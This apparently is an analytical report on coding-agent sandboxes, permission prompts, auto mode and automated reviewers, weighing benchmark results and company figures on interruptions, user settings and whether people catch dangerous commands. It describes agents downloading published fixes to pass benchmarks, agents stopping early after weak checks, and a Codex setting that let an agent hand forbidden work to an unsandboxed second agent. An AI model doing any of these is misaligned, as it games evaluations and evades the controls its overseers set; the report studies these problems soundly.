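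Other benchmarks test the preparation itself by giving the agent a repository and asking it to make the software run. *EnvBench* (2025) collected 329 Python repositories and 665 for the Java family of languages. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), an agent called SetupAgent built correct environments for 20–30% of repositories when it had no reference commands to follow. It succeeded on 44 repositories when it could revise a failed attempt and 11 when it could not. A new attempt often requires downloading a different version of a library. Codex cloud's online setup phase ends before the agent starts, so the user has to do this trial and error in advance.

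Newer agents do better, but their scores depend on how the benchmark defines a working installation. *SetupX* (2026) drew 100 Python repositories from EnvBench. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), the SetupX system set up 92% of them and Claude Code 73%. The same review describes a comparison in which 90% of repositories passed an automatic scan for missing libraries, but only 38% passed when a program actually loaded them. *DeployBench* (2026) accepts a setup only if an experiment from the original research paper runs. Of its 181 recorded failures, 102 came from agents that stopped too early, after checks that did not fully test the task. Installation is a large area of work that would mostly stop without network access, though these benchmarks do not measure the effect of removing it.

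Almost none of this evidence covers private services. A company's code may need an internal package server, a test database or a login that no public benchmark can include. *SideKernel* reports an informal survey of sandbox users, whose difficulties included having to set up tools, shell settings and logins from scratch. A benchmark that supplies a finished container leaves this work out, so its scores understate the burden on a company that relies on private services.

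Computer-use agents probably depend on the network more than coding agents do. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers checked the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and agreed that 67 (18%) should be excluded because they rely on live public services. That is about ten times the share in SWE-bench Verified.

### When the internet supplies the answer

Network access can also inflate scores, because many benchmark tasks come from public projects whose real fixes have been online for years, and an agent can download them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) audited 439 runs in which models from DeepSeek and Qwen had network access, and found that the agent had fetched the published fix in 312 of them. Of the scored runs that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This gap may overstate the benefit, because the tasks with an easily found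 fix may also have been easier. The Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. The researchers discarded every result obtained with web access and began enforcing the offline rule at the network level instead of relying on the prompt. A *DoGBench* pilot with web access had the same problem in 26 of 85 runs.

Comparing open and closed networks on such tasks would therefore exaggerate what an ordinary user loses, because a developer who asks for a bug fix usually can't download a finished one. An allowlist doesn't necessarily solve this, since allowlists tend to include GitHub, where the answers are.

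Strict grading can also exaggerate the loss. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must build the SQLite database program and make it available as a command. Under the strictest policy, all 36 attempts failed. Many of the agents had built SQLite in the permitted workspace, which the official check didn't cover. When Davidovich and colleagues extended the check to that folder, the success rate rose to 80.6%.

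### Start-up time and computing overhead

The isolation itself takes much less time than the failures and workarounds. The light sandbox in *Sandlock* adds about 5 milliseconds. *AgentBound* (2025) ran each of an agent's tool servers, the small programs that connect the agent to outside services, in its own container. This added about 150 to 300 milliseconds to startup on macOS and up to 400 on Debian Linux, with little overhead afterward. These figures exclude the time needed to download and install packages.

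Small virtual machines can start about as quickly. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts the boot time of Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine for cloud servers, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Full virtual machines are heavier. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists a full boot as the overhead of Cowork's isolation but doesn't give its duration. Cowork was originally unusable whenever the boot failed.

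Once a program is running, the slowdown depends more on the type of work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes sequential file reads 20–40% slower. It considers both acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly exchanges messages, but a coding agent may run a build that reads thousands of files, and the slower reads could add up.

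Start-up delays also add noticeable time to short tasks. *Readie* (2026), which presents a faster sandbox, recorded the code that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for 1,084 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks, then ran the same code again in two sandboxes. On two of the benchmarks, replacing the benchmark's own sandbox with the faster one made the whole job 1.2 times as fast, saving about 4 seconds per task on one and 2.5 on the other. Both runs used a sandbox, so the results don't show how long the agent would have taken without one.

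Preparing the environment can take far longer than starting the container. SetupAgent spent about 30 seconds per repository on average, roughly a hundred times the container delays that *AgentBound* measured. Preparation is also the easiest part to save and reuse. OpenAI announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) that caching containers had cut the median completion time of new tasks and follow-ups in Codex cloud by 90%. If that figure is right, a typical user had spent most of the wait on container preparation rather than the model's work. OpenAI gave no times in minutes, and it compared Codex cloud only with its own earlier version.

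## Companies' counts of interruptions and output

Benchmark runs have no user to wait for, so the paired tests can't measure how long agents wait for permission. The companies that sell the agents can count this in their own logs, and three have published results. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that its sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor reported 40% fewer stops in February 2026 (Haugland). At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that stops fell roughly 200-fold once an automated reviewer answered Codex's escalations.

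Anthropic published two more figures on the day it announced that auto mode would become the default. Vorwerck (2026) wrote in *Running auto mode in production*, on Anthropic's product blog, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. In the announcement, Anthropic claimed about 25% more pull requests from auto mode users.

| Figure | Company and date | Measured on | Compared with |
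|---|---|---|---|
| 84% fewer permission prompts | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code with the sandbox | A read-only default that asked before edits and most commands |
| 40% fewer stops | Cursor, February 2026 | Cursor agents in the sandbox | Cursor agents outside it |
| About 200 times fewer stops for approval | OpenAI, April 2026 | OpenAI's internal use of Codex with Auto-review | Manual approval, with the sandbox already on |
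| 9 times longer between interruptions | Anthropic, August 2026 | All Claude Code usage | The previous default |
| About 25% more pull requests | Anthropic, August 2026 | Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode | Not stated |

None of the five comes with a number of users or a margin of error.

### Why 84% and 40% can both be right

Anthropic's 84% and Cursor's 40% are reductions from different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Claude Code's old default prompted users about nearly everything, so there were many prompts to remove. Cursor's baseline was its agents running outside the sandbox, and some of their users may already have had allow rules that removed many of the prompts.

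Suppose an agent's work would set off 100 prompts for a user with no saved rules, and 16 of them are for actions the sandbox doesn't permit, such as reaching a new website. Turning on the sandbox cuts the prompts to 16, a drop of 84%. If a second user has allow rules that already prevent 73 of the other 84 prompts, the sandbox cuts that user's prompts from 27 to 16, a drop of 41%.

The two companies also counted different people. Anthropic counted its own staff, while Cursor compared requests from its customers, about a third of which ran in the sandbox on the platforms that supported it. Some customers outside the sandbox may have approved every command automatically, so their agents would hardly ever stop. Including them would understate how much the sandbox reduces interruptions for someone who answers every prompt. Haugland doesn't say whether Cursor included them, or whether it counted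 stops per request or per hour. Someone who approves each command by hand should expect a reduction in interruptions closer to Anthropic's figure, and someone with a long list of allow rules should expect a smaller one.

The ninefold figure measures time between interruptions. If it refers to the agent's working time, it amounts to about 89% fewer interruptions per hour. Vorwerck doesn't define an interruption, though, and the definition matters because agents stop for reasons other than approval. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified why Claude Code had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the agent's work on one user message). It stopped to get approval or confirmation in only 11% of cases, to offer a choice of approaches in 35%, and because it lacked a password or some other access in 12%. An automated reviewer can't choose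 the approach the user prefers or supply a missing password, so those stops would remain.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, found a much lower share of stops by the agent than Anthropic did. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and told it to correct something after about 46% of their requests.

Interruptions were also falling before auto mode existed. Between August and December 2025, human interventions among Anthropic's staff fell 39%, from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. The sandbox was introduced partway through that period, but better models and more practised users probably contributed too. If the ninefold figure compares recent sessions with older ones, it partly reflects that trend.

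### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate their result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 crossed its boundary, and the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have stopped for the user, so the automated reviewer cut interruptions 240-fold in this snapshot, in line with the "roughly 200x" they report overall.

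Because the ratio rests on only three stops, one more would have made it 180 and one fewer would have made it 360. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and how the user has configured the sandbox.

The figure of 720 is also hypothetical, and it assumes that every boundary crossing produces a prompt. A person who has approved the same command several times is likely to save an allow rule for it. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Those users would have seen fewer than 720 prompts, so Auto-review would have saved them less than the snapshot suggests.

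### From stops to waiting time

A simple formula turns these counts into hours:

*waiting time = actions × share crossing the boundary × share sent to a person × delay per answer*

Assuming a delay of two minutes per approval, manually approving all 720 crossings in the snapshot (10,000 × 0.072) means 24 hours of waiting. With Auto-review, only 3 of the 720 go to a person, and the wait falls to 6 minutes. The wait is 240 times as long with manual approval whatever the delay, but the difference in hours is proportional to the delay.

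| Delay per answer | Manual approval, 720 stops | Auto-review, 3 stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4 hours | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 24 hours | 6 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 180 hours | 45 minutes |

A reviewer much less permissive than OpenAI's can still remove most of the wait. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built his own reviewer, which approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, OpenAI's 720 crossings would lead to 72 stops, or 2.4 hours of waiting at two minutes each.

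Measured delays from permission prompts are hard to find. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues logged their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex, by 43 developers in all, between September 2025 and June 2026. According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, the median wait for a user's next message was about 86 seconds. A tenth of the waits lasted more than about 15 minutes, and 1% lasted more than 11 hours. These waits include reading the agent's answer and deciding what to do next, so a user at the desk probably answers a permission prompt faster, but one who is away takes just as long.

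The same logs give an upper limit for approval delays in Codex. For 248,000 shell commands, SyFI TraceLab compared the time from request to result with the time the command itself ran. The difference, which includes start-up, scheduling and any wait for approval, averaged 1.58 seconds. If 7.2% of those commands had needed a person's approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot, people would have taken at most 22 seconds on average to answer, and 720 stops would take less than four and a half hours in total. However, the logs don't record approvals, so the average could also be small because developers had switched off most of their prompts, even if they answered the remaining ones slowly.

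The formula needs the average delay. The median is a poor substitute because a few very long waits can account for most of the total. In the TraceLab data, waits of more than an hour made up about 90% of all the time that agents spent waiting for a user.

The 24-hour wait would also feel shorter to one person than it sounds, because it is spread over 10,000 actions, which is a lot of work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of GitHub Copilot use by 3.2 million people in June 2026. The average session contained about 44 tool calls. If each call counts as one action, 10,000 actions would fill roughly 230 sessions, and the manual wait would be about six minutes per session. The median session had only 13 calls, which would produce about one prompt at OpenAI's rate.

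Liu and colleagues also found that, in the median session with more than one request, the user's idle time between requests made up 80% of the elapsed time. If the user is away, an agent that finishes six minutes sooner may wait six minutes longer for its next instruction. Finishing sooner helps most when the user is waiting to continue.

### The reviewer's own delay

The formula leaves out the time an automated reviewer takes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a research prototype in which the sandbox steps around an approval took about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. At 0.5 seconds each, OpenAI's 720 reviews would add about six minutes, as much as the three human stops at two minutes each. These timings don't include the reviewing model's response time. If the model took five seconds per review (another assumption), the total wait under Auto-review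 would be about 72 minutes, and the reduction from 24 hours would be 20-fold instead of 240-fold.

That is still a large saving, but an order of magnitude smaller than the fall in stops. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than full access and say OpenAI monitors the added delay, but they give no figure for it.

The other way to save time is to reduce the share of actions that cross the boundary, which cuts the reviewer's work as well as the user's. OpenAI recommends this first when too many harmless actions need review. A user might give the agent write access to a neighbouring project, or add a narrow rule for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. Reducing the share from 7.2% to 3.6% would cut the manual wait from 24 hours to 12. At Cursor, sandboxed agents asked to leave the sandbox most often for internet access, so an allowlist of the usual package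 servers is probably the best first step.

### Parallel agents and overnight runs

The formula adds up the time that agents spend waiting. If the 720 stops fall evenly on four agents working at once, each agent waits for six hours. These waits can overlap, so the work as a whole is delayed by about six hours instead of 24. The user still spends three hours on the 720 prompts, however many agents send them, assuming each takes 15 seconds to read and answer.

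Parallel agents can also make each delay longer, because one person answers all the prompts. An average request in the TraceLab data took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or about 24 seconds per call. With 7.2% of actions crossing the boundary, an agent would stop about once every five and a half minutes of work. Four agents that waited two minutes at each stop would together send the user a new prompt about every two minutes. Few people could do much programming of their own with interruptions that frequent. At Auto-review's rate of three stops in 10,000 actions, a single agent would work for about 22 hours between stops.

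Coding agents still demand some attention when the prompts are gone, and counts of prompts don't measure the effort of watching an agent and checking what it did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how people work with coding agents, most of the developers found supervising the agents demanding even when their own workload fell.

When an agent runs overnight, the timing of the first stop matters far more than the number of stops. If a user starts an agent at 10 p.m. with manual approval and comes back at 8 a.m., the agent would typically need approval within about the first ten minutes at OpenAI's rate of boundary crossings. It would then wait almost ten hours, which equals the total wait for nearly 300 prompts answered in two minutes each. At Auto-review's rate, a seven-hour run of about 1,050 actions would have roughly a 73% chance of finishing without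 a stop, assuming that stops occur at random. In practice they probably cluster, since an agent that needs a blocked website may need it repeatedly.

Zhou told Vorwerck about one such run, in which an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He said only auto mode makes such work possible. Bypass mode would also have run all night, but Nuro considered it too dangerous to allow. During the day, Zhou also opens three or four auto mode sessions at a time and checks on them when he needs to. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their experience shows what enthusiastic users can gain from auto mode. Typical users may gain much less. Even in that article, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto described working in bursts of about twenty minutes. He is there to answer prompts, so each one delays him by minutes at most.

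A long run without interruptions can also contain little work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code telemetry by the software analytics company Jellyfish, describes one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

### Do auto mode users produce more?

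Anthropic presents the 25% figure as evidence that fewer interruptions lead to more output. Its announcement says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs", but doesn't specify whether the comparison is with their colleagues or with their own earlier output. It also doesn't state the period covered or the method used.

Auto mode was still optional when Anthropic published the figure. A few companies had turned it on for everybody, but elsewhere teams or individual developers chose it. People who give agents large, well-defined tasks have the most reason to choose it, and they might well have produced more pull requests in any mode. Heavy users of Claude Code are also more likely to have heard of the option.

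This kind of association can be strong. In Jellyfish's data, turns below the 90th percentile for length produced an average of 0.016 merged pull requests each, while the longest 0.1% produced 0.178, about eleven times as many. The median session lasted one minute and most of the longest turns ran for more than an hour, so the higher output is unsurprising. Developers reserve long runs for bigger tasks. A 25% difference between people who chose auto mode and people who didn't could easily come from the tasks they do. But the figure would understate the gain over manual approval if the comparison group included many people in bypass mode, who don't wait for prompts either.

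Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output. A developer can submit the same change as one request or five. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined a curated set of pull requests written by agents and found that 57.7% of merges happened within six minutes of the request's creation. Merged requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A quick merge may be sensible for a small correction, but a count of pull requests gives that correction the same weight as a feature that took a week.

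Anthropic accepts part of this objection. In *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, it calls pull requests alone "an incomplete measure of developer velocity", though it considers them a close proxy for shipping features. It also reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% inside Anthropic as use of Claude Code grew, but this figure again doesn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

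Anthropic's method of attributing pull requests could also distort the 25% figure. Its customer dashboard labels a merged pull request as assisted by Claude Code if the pull request's lines match code from sessions between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used this method for the 25% figure. If it did, a developer who moved work from another tool to Claude Code would appear to ship more without finishing anything extra.

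A randomised rollout would remove self-selection. Anthropic could have made auto mode the default for a random half of its Team customers in August and for the other half some weeks later, then compared the two halves, counting each user in their assigned half even if they changed the setting. Randomising whole teams would be better than randomising individuals, because colleagues review one another's code and extra pull requests from one person can slow down another. The comparison should include all merged changes, however developers wrote them, as well as changes they later reversed and hours spent on review.

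Anthropic's actual rollout allows a weaker test. Anthropic switched Team customers to the new default in August and left Enterprise customers for later, so it could check whether Team output rose relative to Enterprise output in between. Large companies differ from small ones in many ways, but this would still be more informative than comparing people who chose different modes. Cursor also introduced its sandbox gradually, but Haugland reports only that feedback from inside and outside the company made Cursor confident enough to release it. Neither company describes assigning users at random. Anthropic did commission a controlled study of whether people catch dangerous commands, but its announcement reports no comparable test of output. Auto mode may well have caused some of the 25%, but the published figure doesn't show how much.

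## Which permissions users choose

Users of coding agents choose their own settings, which makes it hard to compare the output of people in different modes. Their choices are still useful evidence, because people who turn off the prompts have usually worked with them for a while first. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and describe Claude Code up to the summer of 2026, before auto mode became the default.

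### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its engineering posts that spring, including *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had put the figure at 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Better models may propose fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but the figure alone doesn't prove this. Most agent requests are harmless, so a person who read each prompt carefully might approve just as many. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of the requests it examined. Testing whether users read the prompts requires mixing a dangerous command in with ordinary ones, and researchers have since run such experiments.

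Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single prompts, so they don't approve everything. But rejecting a plan often just means preferring another approach, and people who ask for a plan before the work starts may be pickier than average. Plans are also easier to judge. A developer can disagree with "replace the payment library" at a glance, but has to work out what a long shell command does first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least.

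### Allow rules that allow nearly everything

A user who tires of a permission prompt can save an allow rule from the prompt itself. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, one option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing it saves a permanent rule in the project's local settings file.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent delete a folder or upload a password file if it does so in Python. Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Claude Code ignores them in auto mode, because they would let the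 riskiest commands skip the classifier, and applies them again when the user leaves that mode.

If both percentages refer to all active users, 48% of active users have a very broad rule and 49.5% have any rule, so almost everyone who writes rules writes a very broad one. If the percentages refer only to users with rules, about 24% of active users have a very broad one. Anthropic's wording fits the 48% figure better. The share was growing by roughly five points every five weeks. Part of that growth may be accumulation, because a rule stays in the file until someone removes it.

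The many OpenAI employees with a `python` rule give up even more protection, because in Codex such a rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues' favourite discovery was a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with no sandbox or prompts. The original agent was still restricted, but it could hand any forbidden job to the second one.

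### Bypass mode and the 62% figure

According to Anthropic's August announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of users who work that way may differ, because some people run far more sessions than others. For example, if 90 users each ran five sessions a week with prompts on and ten users each ran fifteen in bypass mode, bypass mode would account for 150 of 600 sessions, or 25%, but only 10% of users.

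The figure also doesn't separate sessions on an ordinary laptop from sessions in a container or virtual machine, where Anthropic recommends using bypass mode. Someone who runs the agent in a disposable container with no passwords in it gives up very little by turning off the prompts, so the 25% doesn't measure the share of sessions with no protection.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This includes developers who tried bypass mode once and developers who never used it but stopped the prompts for a command such as `npm test`. These choices allow very different things, and Anthropic doesn't publish separate figures for them, so the 62% should not be read as the share of users who work in bypass mode.

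Cursor's closest figure is that a third of requests ran in its sandbox in February 2026, on the platforms that supported it. The other two thirds did not necessarily come from users who had refused the sandbox. Haugland says Cursor introduced it gradually over the previous three months, so some customers may have had little time to try it. Others may have been approving every command by hand, which is stricter than using the sandbox.

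### What public settings files contain

Outsiders can check some of this because thousands of developers have published their Claude Code settings on GitHub. UpGuard (2026), which sells security products, collected 18,470 of these project settings files and counted the rules in them.

| What the rule lets the agent run without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `find`, a search command that can also start other commands | 29.0% |
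| `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl`, which downloads from or uploads to any address | 21.3% |
| `git push`, which sends code to a repository | 19.7% |
| Python | 14.5% |
| Node | 14.4% |
| `bash`, which starts a new shell | 2.6% |

At most 29% of UpGuard's files allowed Python or Node, well below the 43% in Anthropic's figures, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. Each of UpGuard's files covers one project, so a developer with ten projects may have a broad rule in only one of them. UpGuard published in January, five months before Anthropic's count, and Anthropic's category may include other interpreters. UpGuard's sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep this file out of the shared repository. Those who published theirs may be less careful than most, or may have been working on hobby projects with little to lose.

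UpGuard's press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) claims more than these counts support. About a fifth of the files allow `rm` or `git push`, but neither amounts to unrestricted access to a workstation. The rules that come closest, for Python, Node and the shell, each appear in fewer than 15% of files. The counts are also of files rather than developers, so a fifth of files may not mean a fifth of developers.

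Only 1.1% of the files had a deny rule, but many users instead write their limits in ordinary sentences in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the model reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, used a language model to pick out 870 security rules from 481 public files of this kind. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control in Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit.

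A deny rule can enforce the instruction "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent rule, because Claude Code's rules can match commands and file paths but can't detect a password inside a file. The two instructions look equally firm, and Yan points out that the developer gets no feedback about which of them the program will enforce. Some users with no limits in their settings probably believe they have set several.

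### What practitioners report

Settings show what people allowed but not why. The best source so far on their reasons is *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were widespread. The permission questions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had. Respondents could give several answers.

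| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| *Handling a request* | |
| Read it carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| *Overseeing the agent* | |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
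| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share is higher because people were reporting their own carelessness. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a three-hour deadline he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. But 22.4% refused blanket permissions and wanted the agent to ask every time.

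Users' attention also varies with the request. About three quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds did so when a request was unexpected. A 97% approval rate could therefore mean that users approve routine commands quickly and examine the few that seem risky. This would be a sensible use of attention if users can tell from a one-line prompt which commands are risky.

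Survey respondents stated stricter limits than many settings files impose. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never allow root access. But a user who has saved a rule allowing `python` in unsandboxed Claude Code has let the agent read every file the user can read, including sensitive ones. Nobody has matched survey answers to settings, so it isn't known how many people state strict limits but have settings that allow more.

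The sample limits how far these percentages generalize. The researchers recruited through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social media, and asked participants to pass the survey on. More than half of respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong feelings about permissions were probably more likely to answer.

When people can set standing rules, they often postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues report that participants supervising a simulated day of an agent's work chose "ask" for most of their rules, which left the decisions until the agent was about to act. New users who want to be asked can only find out by trying whether they will still answer the hundredth prompt properly.

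### What experienced users do

Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The figures come from Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with 750 sessions or more, that share is over 40%, and interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to a summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki.

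The Decoder concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. They intervene nearly twice as often, but the difference is four interruptions per hundred turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user message set off about ten actions on average. At that rate, an experienced user stops the agent about once in 110 actions and a new user about once in 200, so interruptions are a coarse check.

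The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that, because Claude Code asked for approval by default, some of the rise may reflect users adjusting the product to suit them as they got to know it. The doubling is therefore only weak evidence that experience itself changes people's minds about prompts.

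### Why users loosen the limits

The simplest explanation is that prompts burden users more than they protect them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of damage to users' files, 80 of them involving automatic approval. It notes that users accept the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Gusto told Anthropic that prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode.

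Whether permission prompts are worth the time depends on how rare and how harmful the disasters are. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is for a seriously harmful command, that the user would catch half of these, and that reading and answering a prompt takes 15 seconds. Answering 10,000 prompts then takes about 42 hours and prevents half a disaster on average, so the prompts are worthwhile only if a disaster is worse than losing about 83 hours of work. Losing a company's customer database is easily that bad, but losing an afternoon's edits is not. The same person could reasonably use bypass mode on a hobby project and insist on prompts at work, and 30.8% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful at work.

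Users can choose only from the options their tool offers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect. Anthropic described the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance and bypass mode as needing no maintenance. A user who chose bypass mode from these options disliked the prompts but may still have wanted protection.

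Users may also underestimate the risk, and the best evidence is how broad their rules are. A rule for `python` or `find` looks like permission to use one tool, but it allows much more, which is hard to tell from the prompt for a routine script. UpGuard notes that Claude Code sometimes proposes rules covering a command with any arguments, so some overly broad rules come from users accepting its suggestions. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different ways, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with people becoming less confident when asked for details.

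OpenAI's staff write the same rules and know what Python can do, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. They may still misjudge how often an agent goes wrong, or assume the company's security team would catch the damage.

The explanation most favorable to users is that they now oversee agents by reviewing plans, interrupting the work and checking the finished code, rather than through permission prompts. The plan rejections fit this explanation, as does Anthropic's study of expertise, in which a classifier credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. In the survey, 73.9% of respondents said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand. Developers already check one another's work this way, by reading the finished change rather than approving each step.

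But people also seem to become less careful at final review over time, as they do with prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of pull requests written by agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by the coding agent Devin, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient and 35% became stricter.

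In *SWE-chat*'s collection of real sessions, the share in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over half in recent months. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. *SWE-chat* says this may reflect either better code or less scrutiny. Code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per committed line as code that people wrote themselves.

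Anthropic has its own doubts about relying on users to interrupt an agent. The user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent has gone off track, which becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once. Interruptions and final review can stop an agent from building the wrong feature, but a reviewer who reads the finished code can't retrieve a password that has already left the machine.

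On this evidence, the most convincing explanation for why users turn prompts off is the burden of answering them, and misjudged risk is the most likely reason their permission rules are much broader than necessary. Some oversight has moved from prompts to other checks, but mostly to checks on the quality of the work. These conclusions rest on totals for different groups of people, and better data could overturn them.

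The most useful data would come from the same users before and after they turn off prompts. If they now oversee the agent in other ways, they should reject more plans, interrupt more often or spend longer reviewing the finished changes, but if they only wanted the prompts gone, those habits should not change. Anthropic already records approvals, interruptions and plan rejections, so it could make this comparison without running a new study. It could also report how many bypass sessions run inside a container, and how long users look at a prompt to delete files compared with one to run tests.

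A small experiment could test whether users misjudge the risk of the rules they choose. Claude Code could show a random half of the users who have a `python` rule a one-sentence explanation of what it allows, and a button to replace it with a rule for only the scripts they actually run. If many pressed the button, they had probably not understood the original rule. If nearly all kept it, they had either accepted the risk or not read the explanation.

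The August change of default came with a one-time question about switching to auto mode. People who used bypass mode only to avoid the prompts had good reason to accept, so the share of bypass users who declined would also help show how many object to the limits themselves.

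## Experiments on whether people stop harmful actions

Permission prompts are worth answering only if people use them to stop harmful actions. The earlier break-even estimate of about 83 hours of work per disaster is based on the assumption that users catch half of the harmful commands. Several experiments in 2026 measured what share they catch.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest experiment found a much lower rate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even when the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while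 auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). At the testers' rate, the 83 hours would become about 306.

Testers caught little that auto mode missed. Auto mode allowed 116 harmful commands, and testers stopped only 6 of them, or about 5%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and approved the other 800. Commands that get past the classifier therefore seem to be harder for people to catch as well. If these testers had checked everything auto mode allowed, the share of harmful commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

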